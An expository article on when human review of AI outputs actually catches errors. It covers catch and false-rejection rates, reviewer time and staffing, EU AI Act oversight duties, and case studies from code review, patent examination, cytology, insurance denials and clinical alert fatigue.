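# Predicting whether human review of AI outputs will catch errors at a given workplace

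## What a human review step does and how its success is measured

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) have a human review step, in which a person must approve, correct or reject the system's output before it takes effect. The output might be a diagnosis, a reply to a customer or a change to a piece of software. The step works as a safeguard only if the reviewer notices when an output is wrong and acts on it. Where that rarely happens, the step is called nominal review, because the organisation records it as done but it has little chance of changing a wrong output. How well review works depends heavily on workplace conditions, such as the number of outputs per reviewer, the time for each, and the reviewer's training, pay and authority to overrule the system.

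Teams that run AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools, commonly rely on people to check the outputs. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so fewer people answered each one. Of the 31 who named their evaluation methods, 74% had domain experts, operators or end users validate the outputs. Of the 60 who answered a question on autonomy, 68% run agents that take at most ten steps before a human intervenes. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, some of which described people as the final verifiers in live use. For example, an agent suggests a repair to a running system and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. Respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own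 professional networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed prevalence estimates. The 74% also includes checking during development, and it doesn't measure how many errors the checkers find.

### One output on its way through review

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) illustrate their framework for human oversight with a group of hospitals where an AI tool analyses head CT scans for acute bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability score. A radiologist then looks at the case and signs a report. Suppose the tool gives a low score to a scan that shows a small bleed. What has to go right for the radiologist to stop the error?

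The scan has to reach the radiologist. If the hospitals let the tool clear low-scoring scans automatically, no human sees this one, however good the radiologists are. The radiologist also needs enough time, since a few seconds per case is enough to read the score but not the images. They need ready access to the images, the patient's symptoms and perhaps an earlier scan. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring gets worse when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. Finally, the radiologist needs the skill to recognise a small bleed, which a general emergency doctor covering the same shift may lack.

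Even a skilled radiologist with enough time and access to the images needs a reason to look closely at a scan that the tool has rated as clear. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance discourage this, as does a long run of correct scores. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error. When the tool misses a bleed, the risk is an omission error.

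The last requirement is that the radiologist has the power to change the report, and that the change reaches the people treating the patient in time to affect treatment. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call controls that only seem to give influence "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a procedure that ignores the human's input by default. They also suggest that power can be lost more subtly, when a reviewer who must justify every override in writing lets a doubtful output through because the justification would be hard to write.

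Sterz and colleagues reduce this to four conditions. A person's oversight is effective if and only if the person has causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help), self-control (including the ability to keep paying attention) and intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues split the knowledge condition into finer steps and list five preconditions: the information is available, the overseer detects it, the overseer interprets it correctly, the overseer is able to act, and the intervention is feasible. The two lists overlap heavily, and Kevin Baum and Markus Langer worked on both. Both lists come from argument and a synthesis of earlier research. They can help a manager locate a fault, but they don't include weights for estimating how much that fault reduces the effectiveness of oversight.

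If any stage fails completely, the review is nominal, however well the other stages work. Partial weaknesses compound because the success rates of the stages multiply. Suppose that at each of the six stages (arrival, time, evidence, skill, reason to look, power), 90% of the wrong outputs that reach it continue towards correction. The reviewer then stops only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the wrong outputs, even though nobody in the workplace would notice anything badly broken.

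Nominal review looks much like real review from outside, so telling them apart requires measurement. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on overloaded institutions such as patent offices and scientific journals, describes reviewers who keep approving items and reporting throughput as before, but clear some items in batches and judge others by the submitter's reputation.

### Catch rates, false rejections and the errors that pass

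Let V be the number of outputs that reach review in a period, and p the AI error rate, meaning the share of those outputs that are wrong. The catch rate d is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and stops or corrects. The errors that still take effect then number

V × p × (1 − d).

Suppose the hospitals' tool produces 2,000 outputs a day and 60 of them (3%) are wrong. If d is 80%, the radiologists catch 48 errors and miss 12. If d is 30%, they catch 18 and miss 42. The second group of hospitals still corrects errors every day, but 2.1% of its outputs are wrong after review, compared with 3% without review.

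A reviewer can catch every error by rejecting every output, so measuring success also requires the false rejection rate f, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. In the example there are 1,940 correct outputs a day. At f = 2% the radiologists wrongly change about 39 of them, and at f = 30% they change 582. Some of these changes may send patients for treatment they do not need. Gaube and colleagues point out more generally that human oversight can introduce errors.

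Psychologists have a standard way to combine the two rates, signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell wrong from right from how ready the person is to call something wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to tests of people who check AI-assisted work. In the present notation, the ability to discriminate is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(d) − Φ⁻¹(f),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve (d′ is the traditional symbol and should not be confused with the catch rate d). A reviewer with d = 80% and f = 2% has a d′ of about 2.9. Another with the same catch rate and f = 30% has a d′ of about 1.4. The second is a much weaker judge of scans who makes up for it by being suspicious. A test that scores only caught errors cannot separate the two, and it rewards suspicion. How suspicious a reviewer ought to be is a further matter,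 which depends on what a missed error costs compared with a false alarm.

Most organisations have neither rate to hand. What their software usually records is the override rate, the share of all outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes, rightly or wrongly. It mixes the other quantities together:

override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f.

If 3% of outputs contain errors (p), and the reviewer catches 80% of those (d) and wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs (f), the override rate is 4.3%, and a little under half of the overrides are mistakes. A reviewer who catches far fewer errors and wrongly overrides more correct outputs could have the same override rate. Some overrides have little to do with errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients needed to edit nearly every draft before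 sending it, which would put the override rate close to 100% whether or not the drafts contained anything false.

The count of caught errors, V × p × d, is a more tempting measure but has a worse defect, because it can fall either when the AI makes fewer errors or when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Naito points out that institutions observe and respond only to caught errors. Suppose the hospitals log 48 corrections a day in January and 18 a day in June. If the radiologists are as careful as ever, the tool's error rate is now about 1.1%. The log would look the same if the tool had not changed and the radiologists had largely stopped looking, but managers may well conclude that the tool has improved.

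| Situation | Wrong outputs a day | Caught | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: p = 3%, d = 80% | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| June, if the tool improved: p = 1.125%, d = 80% | 22.5 | 18 | 4.5 |
| June, if checking declined: p = 3%, d = 30% | 60 | 18 | 42 |

More than nine times as many errors reach patients in one version of June as in the other, but the count of corrections is the same in both. The mistake also reinforces itself, because a manager who believes the tool has improved has a reason to give the radiologists less time.

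The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on the reviewers as well as on the AI's accuracy. In the example, a tool that is wrong 5% of the time lets through 20 errors a day if reviewers catch 80% of its errors. That is fewer than half as many as the 3% tool lets through with reviewers who catch 30%. *READY or Not* (2026) builds an evaluation method on this idea, measuring whether the human and the AI together reach the reliability a workflow requires and how much oversight that takes. Across 16 agent systems and 750 cases, systems that performed about equally well on their own could differ substantially in what they cost to deploy with enough human oversight to reach the target.

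The number of errors that get through review also depends on the volume of outputs. In Naito's example, an agency receives three times as many applications because applicants develop their products with AI, while improved screening halves the agency's error rate. The agency then lets through one and a half times as many harmful applications as before. This calculation doesn't account for reviewers having less time for each output as volume grows, which tends to lower the catch rate.

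### Leading and lagging indicators

If the log of corrections cannot show whether review is working, an organisation might wait for complaints, incidents or decisions that someone later has to reverse. These lagging indicators show failure only after errors have passed review. Some workplaces have few other measures. Pan and colleagues interviewed a team whose agent helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers. Feedback on that kind of agent comes through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or patients waiting longer for approval.

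Lagging indicators such as complaints are slow and reflect few of the missed errors. Suppose that one missed error in 500 leads to a complaint, so about 500 wrong outputs take effect for each complaint that arrives. If 12 errors pass each day, a complaint arrives about every six weeks, and a month without one would be unremarkable. If 42 pass, a complaint arrives about every 12 days, but a month without one could still happen by luck. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) raises the same concern on a larger scale. Repeated satisfactory use can increase people's reliance on a system faster than the evidence warrants, and severe failures may be too rare to correct it, so the excess reliance may first become visible in a case with serious consequences. The paper offers this as a perspective and doesn't estimate how often it happens.

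A leading indicator is a feature that an organisation can measure before harm occurs and that predicts a low catch rate. For the hospitals, candidates include the number of scans per radiologist per shift, whether the images open next to the score or in another program, and whether changing a report takes one click or a form. Each corresponds to a link in the chain, and identifying such indicators is the main practical use of dividing the chain into links. They only predict the catch rate, however. Careful reading is implausible at six scans a minute and possible at six an hour, but the slower rate doesn't show that it happens. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong independently of what the reviewer decided, for example by inserting known errors among the real outputs, as Naito suggests for periodic audits.

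### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

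The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

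These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those named above, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products under Annex I.

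The two articles cover much of the chain. They name skill and authority, and they address evidence by requiring that overseers understand and interpret the system. Neither specifies how long a reviewer should have for each output, unless "necessary support" is read to include time, and neither sets a catch rate or requires deployers to measure one. Sterz and colleagues, writing about the text as it stood in 2024, read Article 14's demand for effective oversight as a minimum level that the measures must reach, but the Act attaches no figure to that level. Its closest provision to a numerical standard is a rule for remote biometric identification, which requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. The rule does not specify how accurate those people must be.

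Compliance is therefore hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked to document their oversight under Article 26 point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. The hospitals in the example could produce a chart with qualified, trained radiologists who have the authority to overrule the tool, and still have a catch rate of 30%.

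## Review volume and the time available for each item

Qualified reviewers with full authority will still miss errors if they have too little time for each output. Let V again be the number of outputs that reach review in a period, and let L be the reviewer time that a proper review of one output takes. Reviewer capacity, C, is the number of reviewer hours available in the same period. Every output can get a proper review only if

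V × L ≤ C.

Naito calls C/(VL) the coverage ratio. When it falls below one, some outputs go without review or reviewers spend less time on each, and Naito expects the catch rate to fall either way. The size of the drop has to be measured. Naito describes the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it to institutions that anyone can submit to, where volume can grow faster than staff. The same arithmetic applies in a hospital or a call centre, but an employer that controls its own caseload can restore the balance more easily.

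### The staffing arithmetic

Suppose a company's AI system drafts 2,000 replies to customers a day, and checking one properly takes four minutes. Checking them all takes about 133 hours a day. A reviewer on an eight-hour day might have 5.5 hours for review after breaks, meetings and other duties, so the company needs 25 reviewers. If it has 12, they have 66 hours between them, or about two minutes for each reply.

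V and C are easy to count, but L is harder to measure, and a manager under pressure can make any staffing plan balance by assuming a smaller L. One way to set L is to time careful reviewers on a sample with known errors and see when they stop finding more errors with extra time. The answer varies a great deal between tasks. Content moderators often decide on a post within seconds. Yang, Liao and colleagues (2019) report in *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists* that pharmacists at a Chinese women and children's hospital each checked about 60 prescriptions an hour, and changed over every hour to avoid tiredness. They found errors in 510 of 150,611 prescriptions. The study didn't count the errors they missed, so it can't show whether a minute per prescription was enough.

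A better AI system does not necessarily make L much smaller. Naito divides the reviewer's work into recognising what kind of statement an output makes (a fact, an inference, an opinion), judging it by the standard for that kind, and acting on the judgement. Greater accuracy mainly reduces judging time, and Naito argues that this is largely because reviewers check less once errors are rare.

Volume can grow quickly. The 25 reviewers in the example have 137.5 hours for 133 hours of work. If volume grows by 30% a year, the work will exceed their available hours in about six weeks. By Naito's formula, doubling the team would postpone the shortfall by only 2.6 years.

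### Backlogs, skipped items and thinner review

If 12 reviewers instead of 25 still spend four minutes on each reply, they review 990 replies a day and the other 1,010 join a backlog. After one working week the backlog is 5,050 replies, which is more than another week's work. The catch rate doesn't fall, but customers wait longer and longer.

The company could instead send some replies out unreviewed. Suppose that 3% of replies are wrong and that a proper review catches 80% of errors. If the company chooses the 990 replies for review at random, the reviewers catch about 24 of the day's 60 errors, or 40%.

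The last possibility is thinner review, in which reviewers spend two minutes on each of the 2,000 replies. This beats random skipping if a two-minute check catches more than 40% of errors. But if the company can tell which replies are risky, proper reviews of the riskier half might catch far more than 40%. Skipping also lets the company know which replies nobody checked, whereas thinner review leaves an approval next to every reply.

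Backlogs start to build before V × L reaches C, because work arrives unevenly. A reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock can't save that time for the rush at three. Queueing theory has a simple formula for the standard case of one reviewer, with items that arrive at random and take varying (exponentially distributed) times to review. If u = VL/C is the share of capacity in use, the average wait before a review starts is

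L × u / (1 − u).

With reviews that average four minutes, the wait is 16 minutes when a reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 36 minutes at 90%, 76 minutes at 95% and more than six hours at 99%. Waits are shorter when a team shares one queue, since each item goes to whoever is free first, but they still rise steeply as the team nears full capacity. The 25 reviewers in the example work at 97% of capacity. If one of them is ill, the other 24 have 132 hours for 133 hours of work, and the backlog grows by about 20 replies a day until that person returns. A manager who sees the queue lengthen may well ask everyone to speed up, which makes reviews less thorough even though nobody decided that they should be.

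### A software company that set out to double its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where all three outcomes appeared. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each of them merged. Developers submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main code. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

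| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (before = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (before = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer (before = 1) | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with a silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

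The changes also became longer. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so L probably rose along with V.

As a backlog built up during 2025, the time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished climbed to about 66 hours, then fell in 2026. It fell because more changes bypassed human review, some of them through AI review and automatic approval, and not because reviewers became faster. For pull requests on which a human wrote comments, the same measure rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026.

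Among pull requests that humans still reviewed, the share with a comment fell from about 44% to 31%. The median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before. A silent approval can follow a careful reading of a change that needed no correction, and about half of all pull requests had only a silent approval even before the target. It seems unlikely, though, that the number of changes worth commenting on stayed level while the total number of changes doubled.

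The researchers found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. Automated reviewers may have caught some of the errors that people used to catch. AI-written pull requests also received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones, which suggests that people were still reviewing them.

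Reverts and quick fixes reveal only faults that somebody notices soon, not defects that users have yet to run into, incidents that nobody has traced to a cause, or code that works but is hard to maintain. The follow-up measure also excludes fixes by other developers. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI. Their data are evidence against a collapse in quality but do not show whether the catch rate fell.

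Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large multinational software company. Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI-written code, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. When asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. These are self-reports, and only about 9% of those invited took part.

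The survey found no sign that using AI to help with reviewing relieved the pressure on reviewers, although it ought to raise their capacity. People who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, perhaps because the busiest reviewers are the most likely to try it. Most respondents who answered thought it had made their reviews better and faster.

Some gaps in review also predate AI or have little to do with it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular public repositories and found that 61% had no review. Of the reviewed ones, 59% had only AI reviewers. But in repositories with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, humans had reviewed about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. A low rate of human review for AI outputs is therefore hard to interpret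 without the rate for human-written work at the same workplace.

### Patent examiners with less time

At the software company, the volume, the tools and the review policy all changed within months of each other, so it's hard to isolate the effect of time. That effect is easier to isolate among US patent examiners, who decide whether an invention is new and non-obvious enough to deserve a patent. The Patent Office allots them a set number of hours per application and cuts the allotment by 10 to 15% at each promotion. For applications in artificial intelligence, an examiner at pay grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4.

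Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications. They compared each examiner with the same person at earlier grades, so the results don't just reflect lenient examiners being promoted. Supervisors also assign applications roughly at random within a technical field, so senior examiners probably don't receive better ones.

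As an examiner's time per application fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. The average grant rate over the whole period was 68%. Examiners also seem to have searched less, since their share of the earlier inventions cited in the patents they granted fell by about four points. The share of their rejections based on obviousness, the ground that takes longest to argue, also fell by about four points.

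The extra patents appear to have been poor ones. Owners were about 21 percentage points less likely to renew a patent after four years if the examiner had granted it at GS-14 instead of GS-7, and 42 points less likely after eight years. Renewal costs money, so an owner who lets a patent lapse probably sees little value in it. A lapse is only indirect evidence that the examiner made a mistake, because a worthless patent can still be legally valid.

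The main rival explanation is reduced supervision, since the last two promotions give examiners more authority to sign off their own decisions and some might take advantage of it. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision. Within a grade, grant rates eventually drifted down, possibly because examiners were learning to cope with the shorter time.

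*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, a later study by Frakes and Wasserman (2020), used a better measure of whether the examiner was right. Most of the US drug patents it covers have a twin application at the European Patent Office, which applies similar standards and puts more resources into each case. For secondary patents, which cover features such as how a patient takes a drug, the share whose twins were also allowed in Europe fell by 9.7 percentage points in the year after a promotion that cut the examiner's time. For patents on active ingredients, where examiners have good tools for searching chemical structures, the share fell by 2.3 points, which could be chance. The share for secondary patents rose after the US Patent Office gave every examiner two more hours per application in 2010. That reform involved no promotions, so it strengthens the case that time was responsible.

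An examiner who can't set out grounds for refusal has to grant the patent, so examiners who are short of time err toward approval. AI review steps that require a written reason for every override also make approval the default. The size of the effect may differ in AI review, since patent examiners spend hours on each application and most reviewers of AI outputs spend minutes on each item.

### Scans and Pap slides

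In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya and colleagues, 2015), five radiologists read CT scans at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 readings at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at the faster speed. This was a small pilot study, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

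Reading many images over a year, however, builds skill through practice. Buist and colleagues (2011), in *Influence of Annual Interpretive Volume on Screening Mammography Performance in the United States*, found that radiologists who read more mammograms a year raised fewer false alarms than colleagues who read fewer, and detected cancer about as well. Total workload also did not predict whether clinicians accepted computer alerts. A manager who wants to predict what share of errors reviewers will catch should therefore look at the time available per item before the total number of items.

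US regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 limit how fast cytotechnologists may examine Pap slides for abnormal cells that may lead to cervical cancer. One person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours, which is an average of at least 4.8 minutes a slide. Laboratories may not treat 100 as a target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each cytotechnologist, based on that person's performance, and reassess it at least every six months.

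Computer-assisted screening then raised the pace. The ThinPrep Imaging System scans each slide and selects 22 small areas for the cytotechnologist, who examines the whole slide only if something in those areas looks abnormal. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the system with a limit of 200 slides a day, or 2.4 minutes each. Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) found that accuracy fell significantly at workloads above 100 slides a day (*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging System Leads to Significant Reductions in Screening Accuracy*).

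In 2010 US regulators clarified how laboratories should count slides. A slide counts as half if the cytotechnologist views only the areas the computer selected, and as one and a half if it also needs a full examination. The American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that laboratories average fewer than 70 slides a day per cytotechnologist. The computer had probably reduced L, but not by enough to justify a limit of 200 slides a day.

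### Insurance denials at about a second each

Over two months in 2022, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023). Software called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") picked out treatments that did not match the diagnoses on Cigna's list, and doctors signed the denials in batches. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each.

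Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx is a simple sorting tool and not AI. It said the tool checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures after treatment, so no patient is refused care. If a proper review only requires matching the codes, L is close to zero and there was enough time. If a doctor should look at the patient's file, 1.2 seconds is far too short. Either way, we can't tell from the speed how many of the denials were wrong.

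Policyholders sued Cigna in 2023. They allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna's doctors used the algorithm to deny thousands of claims in bulk without meaningful medical review. At the end of March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed. The legal claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty survived because Cigna's own rules require a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

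The judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he also agreed that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

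Two named plaintiffs remain after a third left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated 12 August. In another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated 24 August, the parties asked the court to extend the schedule. The existing schedule gave them until 30 September to finish questioning witnesses, and they still had to argue whether the case could proceed as a class action. The central question, whether the doctors' review was adequate, was still undecided.

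### Indicators of a time shortage

A manager can calculate the ratio of required to available hours, VL/C, before an AI system goes live. The available hours should include only the time reviewers actually spend on review. The calculation is worth repeating for the busiest hours of the week and for the volume expected in a year's time. A ratio above one means that some items will be reviewed late, inadequately or not at all. A ratio just below one leaves little room for illness or a busy afternoon.

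Once review is under way, the software can usually record how long each item was open, but the average can mislead. A mean of four minutes could come from a team that spends about four minutes on every item, or from one that approves half the items in ten seconds and spends nearly eight minutes on each of the rest. The spread of times distinguishes the two teams, and the share of reviews too short for anyone to have read the item is especially informative. Short times are stronger evidence than long ones, because an item can sit open while the reviewer does something else.

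Coverage is the share of all outputs that a person reviewed. The total has to include outputs that were approved automatically, or coverage will stay near 100% even as human review shrinks. At the software company, a dashboard limited to human-reviewed changes would not have shown the fall in coverage from 89% to 68%.

Managers should compare the number of silent approvals, meaning approvals without comments, with a baseline from the same team, because in some kinds of work even careful reviewers approve many items silently. They should also compare it with the number of comments each reviewer writes. If silent approvals rise with volume but comments don't, the extra items are probably getting little attention, unless the AI's outputs have improved about as fast as their number has grown.

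## Alert fatigue in clinical decision support

Reviewers who have enough time for each item can still stop reading carefully if most items turn out not to matter. Researchers have studied this closely in clinical decision support, software that checks a patient's record and shows the clinician warnings, such as that two prescribed medicines interact, and reminders, such as that a vaccine is due. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier review in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who receive many alerts, especially uninformative ones, respond to them less and less.

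In the head-scan example, most of the AI's outputs were correct and the radiologists had to find the few that were wrong. With alerts, most outputs usually call for no action, so clinicians get used to rejecting them, and the main danger is that they also reject the few that matter. Alert fatigue therefore leads mainly to a high false rejection rate. Where software flags suspect AI outputs for a human reviewer, alert fatigue can also lower the catch rate, because a reviewer who dismisses a correct flag lets an error through.

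### From noticing an alert to acting on it

A clinician has to notice an alert, work out what it is about, judge whether it matters for this patient and choose a response. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* and found that fatigue could interfere at each of these stages. Some doctors no longer noticed certain alerts, mostly ones that appeared only as an icon or flag. Others recognised a pop-up by its title or colour and cancelled it without reading the rest. Some did weigh each alert and found the effort tiring. A quick dismissal wasn't always a failure, since some alerts that doctors overrode at once had still prompted them to consider something useful.

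Ancker and colleagues describe two mechanisms that could produce high override rates. Under cognitive overload, clinicians receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort, and uninformative alerts add to the load. Under desensitisation, clinicians respond less to an alert the more often they have seen it. A hospital should address overload by removing uninformative alerts and simplifying the work around them, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look so that they seem new. Restyling alerts does not reduce overload, because clinicians still have as much information to sort.

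### A test of overload and desensitisation

Ancker and colleagues investigated which mechanism was at work using the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

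The test for overload compared clinicians with one another. The likelihood of accepting any given reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per patient encounter, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. A reminder was a repeat if the clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. The researchers used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they could not check over a million alerts by hand. About 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats.

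Clinicians who saw more patients or had more encounters in a year were no less likely to accept alerts. This is consistent with the evidence that rushed reviewers miss more errors, because a yearly total is a poor measure of how rushed each visit was, and the study had no data on time pressure.

A 30% fall in acceptance with each additional reminder is steep enough to cancel the benefit of adding one. Suppose clinicians accept 20% of reminders when they receive three per encounter, or 0.6 reminders. With four they would accept 14%, or 0.56 reminders, and with five, 9.8%, or 0.49. If the extra reminders cause the fall, clinicians at a clinic that adds a fourth reminder will accept fewer reminders in total.

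The study was observational, so the cause is uncertain. Clinicians who receive many reminders may have patients whose needs don't all fit into one visit, and the statistical adjustment for the number of illnesses may not fully account for this. Overrides could also cause repeats, because a dismissed reminder may come back at the next visit. Clinicians overrode repeats 88% of the time when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it.

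To test for desensitisation, the researchers followed six newly launched reminders and checked whether acceptance peaked early and then declined. Only a flu vaccination reminder showed that pattern, probably because patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample. The clinicians were also receiving thousands of other alerts a year, so they may have been desensitised to alerts before the new ones appeared.

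Other studies did find a decline. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The Australian doctors also described becoming desensitised. Newton and colleagues report that alerts made some of them anxious at first, but the anxiety faded. Some became careful again after making a mistake or changing roles, but tended to gradually go back to clicking through alerts automatically.

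The evidence for overload is mixed too. The review that reported override rates of 49% to 96% found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, and a later study also found no correlation. Comparisons between hospitals may hide an effect on individual clinicians, because a hospital with few alerts may still have bad ones. Two other studies that Ancker and colleagues cite used measures closer to attention. In a randomised trial of public health messages, each additional message per week reduced by 41% the odds that recipients remembered a message's content. In a review of patient charts, the only factor that predicted inappropriate overrides of drug interaction alerts was the number of non-critical alerts arriving at the same time. On balance, overload has better support than desensitisation, and removing uninformative alerts is a sensible remedy even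 if both occur.

### Why most alerts for rare problems are false

The positive predictive value of an alert is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. It depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that trigger an alert, specificity is the share of problem-free cases that don't trigger one, and prevalence is the share of all cases that have the problem. True alerts make up sensitivity × prevalence of all cases, and false alerts make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence), so

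positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

Take an alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity for a condition that affects 2% of patients. Of 1,000 patients, 20 have the condition and 16 of them trigger an alert. The other 980 don't have it, but 10% of them, or 98, trigger an alert anyway. Only 16 of the 114 alerts are true, so the predictive value is about 14%. The same software performs very differently where the condition is more or less common:

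| Prevalence | True alerts per 1,000 patients | False alerts per 1,000 patients | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 | 99.5 | 4% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |

When a problem is rare, raising specificity increases the share of alerts that are correct much more than raising sensitivity does. At 2% prevalence, a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is correct in 14% of its alerts. Raising sensitivity to 100% increases that share only to 17%. Raising specificity to 99% instead increases it to 62%, because it removes nine in ten false alerts.

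### When an override is a mistake

A clinician who handled all 114 alerts correctly would override 98 of them, or 86%, but one who overrode 86% of the alerts at random would miss about 14 of the 16 patients with the condition. Ancker and colleagues suggest that something like random overriding may happen, because people tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it proves right, a habit called probability matching. To tell the two clinicians apart, someone has to check whether the overrides were justified.

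*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined how clinicians responded to drug interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and clinicians accepted 40% of the rest. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496, or 68%, to be appropriate. The other overrides exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and damage to the heart. The sample covers only the most frequent overriders, so the share of appropriate overrides could differ among their colleagues.

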